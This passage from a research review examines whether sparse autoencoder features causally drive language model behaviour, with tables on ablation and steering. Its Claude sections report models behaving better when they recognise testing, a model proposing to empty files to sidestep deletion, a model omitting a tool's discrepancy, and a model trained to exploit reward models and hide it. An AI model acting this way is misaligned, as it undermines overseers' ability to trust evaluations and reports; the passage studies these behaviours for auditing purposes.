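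Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question, and they studied neurons and similar components rather than SAE features. They also chose the later components for having output directions that favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. But the pattern recurred in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

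There is also evidence of cancellation in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that this helps explain why steering needs such large pushes. By the same reasoning, ablating a feature should change little if the next layer would have removed much of its contribution anyway. But they measured the outputs of whole layers, so their results don't show which features the next layer cancels. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so this kind of correction cannot be the only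 source of compensation.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested for redundancy among SAE features by ablating more and more of them at once. Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on GPT-2 Small's layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 indirect-object prompts. The prompts used 16 names, and for each name at least one feature was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name.

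Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the answer was the name that feature is selective for, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then ablated several features together and averaged the effect over all prompts.

| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
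|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that GPT-2 has redundant pathways for the task. But the joint ablation is weak evidence for redundancy, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. Removing all ten takes away only one relevant feature on most prompts, and none on the rest. Ablated separately, the features have an average effect of about 0.65. If all 16 names are the answer equally often, removing the ten features should lower the overall average by 0.65 × 10/16, or about 0.41, even without redundancy, which is close to the measured drop of 0.39.

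The accuracy figures add little because the right name leads by 3.71 logits on average and usually stays ahead after losing 0.67. The study does show that removing a name's feature takes away only about 18% of the model's preference on average, and about 31% for "Jane", the name with the largest effect. The rest could come from other features for the same name, from the reconstruction error, or from heads in later layers that read the name at its original position. Each may contribute separately, as in the second row of the toy table, instead of duplicating the others. A better test would ablate every feature related to "Mary" on prompts where Mary is the answer.

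A small ablation effect may also be due to the wording of the prompt. In the same study, Munigety changed the sentence from "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave..." to "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed...". The features were still strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Testing only the second wording would have made that feature seem nearly useless.

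### Ablating the features for one task together

The joint ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* are more informative because the features in each set were usually active on the same prompts. The researchers used four tasks that Gemma 2 2B can learn from examples in the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, assigning labels based on trigger words, applying a rule about invented categories, and translating a word. For each task, they selected features active at the final token on at least 90% of the examples. They then took examples that the model normally answers correctly and set all of these features to zero at that token, while keeping the reconstruction error.

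The table gives accuracy after ablating the selected features, followed by the average accuracy after ablating random groups of the same size. The random features were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Brackets show the number of features in each group. Matryoshka SAEs are a variant of TopK SAEs that learn several nested dictionaries at once.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
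|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% (5) | 65.1% / 95.7% (5) | 64.3% / 95.8% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% / 93.4% (25) | 18.4% / 93.6% (9) | 19.9% / 94.7% (14) |
| Invented rule | 71.3% / 94.4% (78) | 47.1% / 95.7% (22) | 17.9% / 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% (27) | 72.9% / 98.2% (14) | 66.0% / 97.5% (16) |

Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 12 combinations, with losses of between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the groups contribute to the tasks at natural strengths. The accuracy tests removed each group as a whole, so they don't establish redundancy within a group, and one or two features might account for most of the loss. The researchers caution that the results don't show every selected feature is necessary.

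Removing five ReLU features lowered the model's performance on copying by 4.3 points, while removing five TopK features at the same layer and token lowered it by 34.9. The small ReLU effect therefore cannot mean that the model makes little use of that part of the residual stream when it copies. The ReLU dictionary may spread the relevant signal over more features, including some that are active on too few examples to pass the 90% threshold, or leave more of it in the error.

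Even when ablating features together has a large effect, the model may have other ways to produce the behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that behaviour suppressed through SAE features can often return while those features stay suppressed.

### Features that predict correct answers

Redundancy is a less convincing explanation when groups of features also have little effect. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) looked for features that affect calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) in 7-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. They chose 300 features from their SAE, partly for their correlation with errors in the model's confidence. Ablating these features one at a time changed calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points.

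Steering with the 50 to 300 features that seemed most useful in the ablations did not help either. Steering with the top 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.14. By contrast, a probe trained on the full activations reduced calibration error by about half on average. Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is distributed across the activations, so individual features capture too little of it.

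That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show that the model uses this information. The probe uses the activations to predict how far each answer's probability is from the ideal, then corrects the final probabilities directly, without changing what later layers receive. Its success is therefore evidence only of an association between the activations and those errors.

The failure of group steering fits the redundancy explanation a little less well, because steering several features at once should have a visible effect if they carry the same signal. However, the researchers ranked the features by the effect of ablating each one alone, and those effects were close to zero, so the ranking may have been mostly noise. They did not report ablating all 300 together, which would have tested redundancy more directly.

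### Steering in both directions instead

In response to these problems, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) steers with each feature in both directions instead of relying on single ablations. The paper studies how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character and the characters it plays. It argues that ablation removes only one of several carriers of the same information, whereas steering adds a signal that later layers can respond to however many other carriers exist. Steering both ways also sometimes revealed two seemingly unrelated effects. For example, some features made stories more vivid when amplified and brought back the assistant character when suppressed.

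Danilov and colleagues report that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. If they knew this from steering, the check shows only that steering and ablation disagree. The result would count as a failure of ablation only if they had other evidence that the unsteered model used the feature.

A drawback of steering is that it moves the model away from its ordinary activations. Danilov and colleagues steered each feature at every token by twice its highest recorded activation, and acknowledge that this fixed strength is a convention. They therefore draw conclusions only from the direction and consistency of an effect, not from its size. For each feature, another language model read 72 steered texts, divided into six groups of 12 by type of prompt and direction of steering. A feature passed if, in each of at least two groups, 10 or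 more of the 12 texts showed the effect.

Many random directions passed too. The researchers tried 50 at each of three layers, scaled to match the activations of real features, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed. Depending on the layer, the researchers classed 69–85% of these as indistinct, with no clear effect that held across the groups, compared with 21–26% of the real features. None of the random directions brought back the assistant character.

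The comparison supports the more specific findings, but it also means that passing the steering test is, by itself, only weak evidence about a particular feature. Random directions are also a weaker control than other features from the same dictionary. Steering therefore avoids many of ablation's false negatives but produces more false positives. It may be more useful for finding features that have similar effects on the model's output, which researchers could then ablate as a group at the tokens where they are naturally active.

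## Whether the causal role of features changes with model size and capability

The agreement features in Pythia-70M reproduced nearly all of the behaviour in Che and Li's tests, while the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, a model roughly 30 times larger, reproduced very little. This is weak evidence that features matter less in larger models, because the two tests also differed in the number of features and layers edited, the model developer, the kind of SAE and the task.

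### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to keep the rest of the experiment the same. The models should come from one family, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training data. The SAEs should all be of the same type, with the same training recipe and the same number of features active at a time.

Dictionary width is harder to equalise because several rules are reasonable. A researcher could give every model the same number of features, the same number per dimension of the residual stream, or as many as it takes to reach the same reconstruction error. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a dictionary of 16,384 features is 7.1 times as wide as the stream in the smaller model but only 4.6 times as wide in the larger one. The larger model would need about 25,500 features for the same ratio. It isn't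 obvious which rule is best for a causal comparison, but researchers should at least choose one before they see the results, since different rules could produce different trends.

Comparisons between model sizes should use layers at the same relative depth. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features at every layer of Gemma 2 9B. The logit they measured changed by an average of −0.010 at layer 12 and −0.209 at layer 20. The halfway point is around layer 20 in this model and layer 12 in the 2-billion-parameter version. Comparing layer 12 in both would therefore make the larger model's features look about 20 times weaker than they are at the matching depth.

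Finally, every model has to be able to do the task, and the effects have to be measured on a common scale. A one-logit drop may be large in one model and small in another, so it is better to report each effect as a share of the natural contrast, as Che and Li do.

Most comparisons of small and large models don't meet several of these conditions. Duan's four models came from four different families. Claude 3 Sonnet's size is undisclosed, and the best-known results on it came from steering features well beyond their natural range. AxBench did use two sizes of Gemma 2 with SAEs from one collection, and SAE features had similar steering scores in both. But those scores measure how well the features can control the model's output, not whether the model uses them.

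### Single-token features in six models

Cho and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, although their main aim was to compare SAE families. They analysed 3.9 million features from public SAEs for six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 9B. They looked for single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". It is fairly clear what each of these features should represent, so researchers can look for the same feature in another SAE.

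Cho and colleagues found single-token features in two ways. The first method selects a feature if a single word dominates the texts that activate it most strongly. The second compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's input embedding of each token, and selects the feature if one token matches much better than any other. They used the second method to choose features for ablation, because the first finds almost none in the Llama Scope SAEs.

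Cho and colleagues zero-ablated each single-token feature, kept the reconstruction error, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token, averaged over every position where the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text. As controls, they ablated random features from the same SAE that had similar activation strengths but were not single-token features, and measured the effect on the same token at the same positions. They then tested at each layer whether ablating single-token features lowered the logit more than ablating the controls did, and corrected for the number of tests.

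They did so in 178 of 208 layers, counting a layer once for each dictionary. The table covers the seven combinations of model and SAE family that Cho and colleagues tested at full depth. They tested only one layer of GPT-2 Small, which also showed a significant drop. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs. "Downstream damage" means that ablating a layer's features significantly changed how strongly at least one later layer represented the token, as measured by the logit lens. The last column gives the share of features whose token stayed within about twice its original rank at the layer of the ablation.

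| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant logit drop | Median change in logit | Layers causing downstream damage | Token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
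| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

A significant drop can still be small. Outside Llama, the median effects are tiny, though the averages are larger because some features have much stronger effects. The test also measures something narrower than the word "necessary" in the paper's title suggests. When a feature for "triangle" is active, the model has usually just read that word, so the ablation measures how much the feature supports writing "triangle" again, which is seldom the right continuation. The drop shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the model needs the feature to predict text well.

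The selection method could also explain some of the drop, because it picks features whose directions point towards their tokens. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing single-token features with the other features that point most closely towards the same tokens. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. The check is weaker in Llama, where the comparison features pointed towards the tokens much less closely than the single-token features did.

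### Two sizes of Gemma 2

The study's cleanest size comparison is between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which share a tokenizer and have SAEs from the same collection with the same number of features. Ablation lowered the logit significantly at every layer of both models. The median drop was about twice as large in the 9B model, and somewhat fewer of its tokens kept their rank. This comparison therefore shows no sign that features have less effect in the larger model.

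This doesn't show that the larger model's features have more effect, because the two models' logits may not be on the same scale. The larger model's dictionary is also narrower relative to its residual stream, so each feature may have to carry more of the signal. And two models only about four times apart in size can't establish a trend.

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are less common in larger models. With the activation method, prevalence falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. They calculate these percentages by dividing the number of single-token features in all layers by the width of one layer's dictionary. GPT-2 Small's 364 single-token features are 1.48% of the 24,576 features in one dictionary, but about 0.12% of the features in all 12.

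Some of the fall in prevalence may come from differences between the dictionaries. GPT-2's dictionaries are 32 times as wide as its residual stream and use a different activation function from Gemma's. When Cho and colleagues compared narrower dictionaries for GPT-2, prevalence fell to 0.8% at four times the width of the residual stream. Width explains much less of the difference between the two Gemma models. If prevalence varied with width in Gemma as it does in GPT-2, going from 7.1 to 4.6 times the width of the residual stream would lower prevalence by about an eighth, but the reported fall is 70%.

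The method of counting matters more. When counted by decoder direction, single-token features make up an average of about 0.62% of a layer's dictionary in Gemma 2 2B and only slightly less, 0.55%, in 9B. This method measures prevalence poorly because one of its criteria admits only the top 1% of each layer's features. The paper seems to mix the two methods when it reports that prevalence in the first layer falls from 0.50% in the 2B model to 0.01% in the 9B model. The 0.50% matches the 82 features counted by decoder direction in the 2B model, but the same method gives 76 features, or 0.46%, in the 9B model.

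Features could keep their causal role even if prevalence really did fall. A larger model's dictionary might have fewer entries for single words and more for phrases or abstract concepts, and each of those could have just as much effect.

### Early and late layers

In the Gemma models, direct damage generally rises with layer depth, while downstream damage falls. Ablating a feature in the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating one in the first quarter, depending on the SAE family. Downstream damage was greatest for early layers, with a total 4 to 16 times that of late layers across the four combinations of two models (Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B) and two SAE families. Direct damage also generally rises with depth in Gemma 2 9B.

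This makes sense because a late feature's contribution has few layers left to pass through, so much of it reaches the output unchanged. An early feature feeds into many later computations, which may turn its signal into something other than support for the original word. Total downstream damage also differs partly because an early layer has more layers after it to count.

The pattern does not hold in Llama 3.1 8B, where direct damage peaks at layer 1, with an average drop of 1.83 logits, and is much smaller in the last few layers. Comparing only an early layer from each model would show far stronger features in Llama than in Gemma, but the difference would shrink or disappear near the output.

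### The choice of dictionary

Cho and colleagues conclude that differences between SAE families are larger than the effect of model size within a family. Comparisons on a single model support this most convincingly. In Gemma 3 1B, switching from Gemma Scope to BatchTopK SAEs made the median effect nine times as large and doubled the number of layers with a significant drop. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the feature for the "al" in "et al." lowered the logit by 0.38 with one family and by 2.72 with the other.

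The two families agreed better on some kinds of token than on others. In Gemma 2 2B, paired features for the same token damaged a similar number of later layers in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics, compared with 29% of pairs for function words such as "the". Cho and colleagues suggest that common words appear in so many contexts that several features can represent them jointly, and that different recipes divide the representation among features differently.

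The number of features an SAE allows to be active at once can also change how much ablating one feature affects the output. In TopK SAEs of the same width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating a single-token feature lowered that token's logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 features active at a time, but only 0.036 with 100. This is a fourfold difference, compared with a twofold difference in medians between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. We would expect such a drop if more active features divide the same signal into smaller parts. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend.

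The contrast between Llama Scope and the other families is less well supported. The paper's abstract describes it as a difference on the same base model, but all the reported tests of Llama Scope SAEs use Llama 3.1 8B or DeepSeek-R1 8B, and none of the other families' SAEs come from those models. The difference could therefore be due to the language models, their tokenizers or the SAEs themselves.

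It is also unclear whether Llama Scope features are redundant, as Cho and colleagues argue. They infer redundancy from tokens that keep their rank after the ablation, but ablating a feature with no effect would also leave the rank unchanged, as nearly all the controls did. Llama's features do have an effect, with the largest median logit drop in the study. The rank measure may miss changes when a token starts far down the list, because a token can fall from 10,000th to 20,000th and still count as having kept its rank.

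The paper also reports that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families. BatchTopK features did more damage than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features, but when Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with similar training, the JumpReLU features lowered their tokens' ranks more. The training data, width or other differences in how the SAEs were built could therefore be responsible. The reversal also depends on the measure, since in the same layer the TopK SAEs with 25 active features had larger average effects on the logit than the JumpReLU SAEs.

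### Model suites with a common recipe

A better test would train one kind of SAE on several sizes of the same model. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, came close to this design while pursuing a different question. They trained a relative of the transcoder whose features at one layer predict the features at the next, and compared it with seven other methods in eight models:

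| Family | Sizes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 355 million, 774 million |
| Pythia | 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion |

In the researchers' own method, every dictionary is 16 times as wide as the residual stream, and 32 features are active at a time after the final stage of training. They trained everything with five random seeds and compared steering at strengths that changed the output by equal amounts. This design holds the model family, the training recipe and the ratio of dictionary width to residual stream width constant within each of two sets of three models.

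But the largest model in each family is only about six times the size of the smallest, and none of the eight models is large by current standards. Dictionary training may also favour the small models. In the final stage, the researchers split a billion tokens among the layers, so each pair of adjacent layers in GPT-2 Large got about 28 million. GPT-2 Small has a third as many layers, so an equal split would give each pair about 83 million, even though its dictionaries are smaller and should need less training. If features in GPT-2 Large had weaker effects, undertrained dictionaries might be the reason.

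Kaneko and colleagues report that ablation effects were concentrated in the most active features, but they designed the study to compare training methods within each model. Testing for a trend across the three model sizes would require a separate analysis that uses the same task and a common scale for the effects.

Two public collections cover a much wider range of model sizes. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen models from 1.7 billion to 35 billion. Researchers could use either one to copy features' natural values between matched prompts at every size, as Che and Li did in single models. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Kaneko and colleagues ran such a test, so their results don't show whether larger models rely on SAE features more or less than smaller ones do.

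### Capability without extra size

Larger models are usually more capable, and capability separately affects the results of causal tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak model declines 31% of questions about unfamiliar films and 29% of questions about familiar ones, while a stronger model declines 70% and 20%. If installing a feature's value raises declining by one percentage point in both models, it reproduces half of the natural difference between the two kinds of question in the weak model and 2% in the stronger one. The first figure is almost meaningless because a two-point difference could easily be noise, so researchers need a model that shows a behaviour clearly before they can test what mediates it.

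The carried 1 in addition, which the MIB benchmark tests, may be a real example of a change with model size, since every method was at chance in Gemma 2 2B but learned directions did better in Llama 3.1 8B.

Greater capability can also change which prompts are suitable. A 27-billion-parameter model may correctly answer questions about a film that a 2-billion-parameter model gets wrong. Researchers can check which questions each model answers correctly and choose prompts accordingly, as Ferrando and colleagues did for Gemma, but then the models are tested on different questions. If researchers instead keep only the questions that produce the behaviour in every model, the results may not apply to the harder questions that only the larger models can answer.

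Training can also change a model's behaviour without making it larger. DeepSeek-R1 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning, and it has the same number of layers and parameters. Yet Cho and colleagues found that the median effect of a single-token feature is about 120 times smaller in the reasoning model. The reasoning training may not be the cause, since the dictionaries may not fit the two models equally well. But a difference this large between models of the same size shows that factors other than size could easily affect a comparison across sizes.

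Researchers could separate the effects of size and capability by comparing a finished small model with an earlier version of a larger model that does the task equally well. They could also hold size constant and follow features through training. OpenAI's work on misaligned versions of GPT-4o did this for fine-tuning, and Anthropic has done something similar for the later stages of training.

### Signs of testing in Claude

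Developers now use interventions on internal representations to check how models might behave outside tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, its results will make it look safer than it is. In 2025, Anthropic examined this possibility before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the model's safety tests, describes two kinds of evidence.

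The first kind is correlational and comes from SAE features. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the features that strengthened most represented fake, fictional or machine-generated content. In one set of artificial scenarios, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" strengthened more than any other. For those scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only while the model read the prompts, so the increase could not come from the model's remarks about being tested. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

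This shows that training can strengthen a feature without enlarging the model. But the feature may be responding accurately to artificial scenarios without affecting the model's behaviour.

The second kind of evidence is causal. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to testing and found that misaligned behaviour sometimes increased, mainly by cooperating with misuse or going along with leading scenarios. The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the representation. Even in the worst case, the model showed no more misalignment than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that the model said much less often that it was being tested.

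According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the interventions behind these results used both SAE features and directions from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that presents a scenario as fiction and one that presents it as real. The finding that recognising a test affects Sonnet 4.5's behaviour therefore can't be credited to SAE features alone. Suppression is also a form of steering, so it is evidence that these features and directions can control the model's behaviour, not that the model uses them.

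Anthropic ran similar interventions on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, using only directions from contrasting prompts. It tried four directions that should all have represented awareness of being tested. Suppressing one of them made the model mention testing less and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other three had much smaller effects, as did control directions about unrelated subjects. In tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed.

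So a plausible label did not reliably predict a direction's effect here either, even though no SAE was involved. Anthropic also points out that the model may recognise attempted misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, suppressing that suspicion would remove a safeguard that also works in ordinary use, and the increase in misbehaviour would overstate the difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment.

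The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used SAE features differently. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts from training when selected features were unusually active. For example, a feature for guilt and shame was active when the model proposed emptying files as a way around deleting them. Flagging requires only that a feature be associated with a behavior, because a person or another model can then read the transcript to see what happened. The notes also report that representations of positive emotion reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.

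None of this evidence shows a trend with model size. Anthropic does not disclose how large these models are, and it changed the training, the tests and the directions between releases. Outside researchers also cannot repeat the interventions, because they don't have the models' weights.

### Natural language autoencoders

Since 2026, Anthropic has also used a method that describes activations in sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*, and the other, which they call the activation reconstructor (AR), tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

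$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

The text replaces an SAE's list of active features. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against comparing the three models by size, because they chose the training budget separately for each one.

The method is appealing because people can read its output directly. SAEs and attribution graphs produce complex results that still need interpretation, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the audit of Opus 4.6, the texts described the situation as a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested.

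Like a readable feature label, a readable description does not prove causation, and these descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the effect of editing some of them. Opus 4.6 completed the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made similar changes throughout the description. They then rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

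In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but revealed in the prompt that it would earn a reward for an even one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered with a random direction. This result is more informative than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not contain the answer it was meant to produce. Both experiments still share the weaknesses of steering with SAE features, because they rely on steering and the edit has to be strong enough to work.

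SAEs did poorly in one direct comparison with a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. AI agents tried to find the underlying cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the agents reported finding none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

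The failure was in finding a concept, not in a causal test. The researchers had trained this SAE on general text, whereas an earlier study found that SAEs could help agents when the SAEs' training data included documents about the biases. Still, the result suggests that a developer with limited time may prefer descriptions to features when it doesn't yet know what to look for.

Features remain useful for checking a specific explanation. In one case from the audit, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did.

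Anthropic is also still working on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) included preliminary work that uses a feature's connections to later layers to predict whether it will steer the model, and *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described SAEs that average over a whole turn of conversation. But if audits rely more on written descriptions and contrasting prompts, they will produce fewer interventions on SAE features in the largest models. That shortage would reflect developers' choice of tools and would not be evidence that features lose their effect as models grow.

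## What it costs to train autoencoders on larger models

The compute needed for training also limits which models researchers can study. They run the language model on billions of tokens, collect its activations and train an SAE to reconstruct them. They repeat the training for each layer and for each site within a layer (the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output), often at several widths and sparsity levels. The dictionary width and the number of SAEs determine which step takes the most compute.

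### Computing, storing and training

Let *d* be the length of an activation vector and *m* the dictionary width. The encoder and decoder matrices have *dm* entries each, so an SAE has about 2*dm* parameters. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the usual rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

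$$C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 6 \times 2dm = 12\,dm$$

These operations come from six matrix products, each of which takes about 2*dm* operations. One computes the feature activations, another rebuilds the vector, and the other four compute gradients.

Running the language model needs no gradients, so it takes only about two operations per parameter:

$$C_{\text{model}} \approx 2N$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses on each token. If the SAE is trained on activations from a layer halfway through the model, researchers can stop the forward pass there and save about half of the computation.

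Researchers can pass the activations straight to the autoencoder or save them to disk. A token of text is a single integer, but its activation vector in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 3,584 entries and takes up 14,336 bytes at 32-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations for Gemma Scope because they wanted to train many autoencoders on the same data. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Passing them straight on makes more sense when disk space is short or when researchers already know which autoencoders they want.

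Reading the data back from disk can also slow training. The disks had to deliver more than a gibibyte per second to keep up with the training of a single SAE for this model, so the team built servers that shared each batch of activations among several training runs.

### A worked example

Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens and those with about a million features on 16 billion. The formulas give these costs for one SAE of each width on Gemma 2 9B, with the whole model running on every token:

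| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the SAE | 117 million | 7.5 billion |
| Operations per token to train the SAE | 0.7 billion | 45 billion |
| Operations per token to run Gemma | 18 billion | 18 billion |
| Total to train the SAE | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Total to run Gemma | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Disk space for the activations | 57 terabytes | 229 terabytes |

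For the narrow SAE, running Gemma accounts for 96% of the computation. For the wide one, training the SAE accounts for 71%. Running Gemma and training the SAE take equal computation when *m* = *N*/6*d*, which is about 420,000 features for this model.

A single run of Gemma produces the activations for all 42 layers, at three sites each, so researchers can use the same run to train a whole suite of SAEs. Training 126 narrow SAEs, one per site, takes about 89 billion operations per token, roughly five times as many as running Gemma.

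The compute needed to train an SAE on every layer of a typical transformer grows in proportion to the model's size. A layer has about 12*d*² parameters, where *d* is the width of the activation vector, so running *L* layers takes about 24*Ld*² operations per token. If each SAE's dictionary is *e* times as wide as the activation vector, training the SAEs takes 12*eLd*² operations per token, which is *e*/2 times as many as running the model, whatever its size. With *e* = 16, that is about eight times as many. Total training compute grows faster than model size only if larger models need relatively wider dictionaries or more training tokens.

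### Scaling laws for reconstruction

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders of many widths on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models that ended with GPT-4. Wider dictionaries took more tokens to train to convergence, the point where further training barely reduces the error. In the GPT-4 series, the number of tokens grew roughly as the dictionary's width to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as wide therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and since each token also takes ten times as much compute, the total compute rises about 45-fold.

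For GPT-4, they fitted the error at convergence to a formula in the width *m* and the number of active features *k*:

$$L(m,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second depends only on *k*, so widening the dictionary can't bring the error below it. The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β*ₖ* = 0.26, β*ₘ* = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. They give the errors below, on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation.

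| Active features | 131,000 features | 1 million | 16.8 million | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Widening the dictionary reduces error only slightly relative to the extra computation it takes. With 32 active features, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many features. Training this wider dictionary takes over 1,000 times as much computation, partly because it needs more tokens. The floor comes from the fitted curve and can't be a true limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly. The formula also fails when *k* approaches the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

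Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues had expected a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 to need a very large number of features. Their measurements fit the idea that larger models have more features but don't establish it, because reconstruction error could also rise if a larger model's activations contain more structure that a sparse sum of directions captures poorly.

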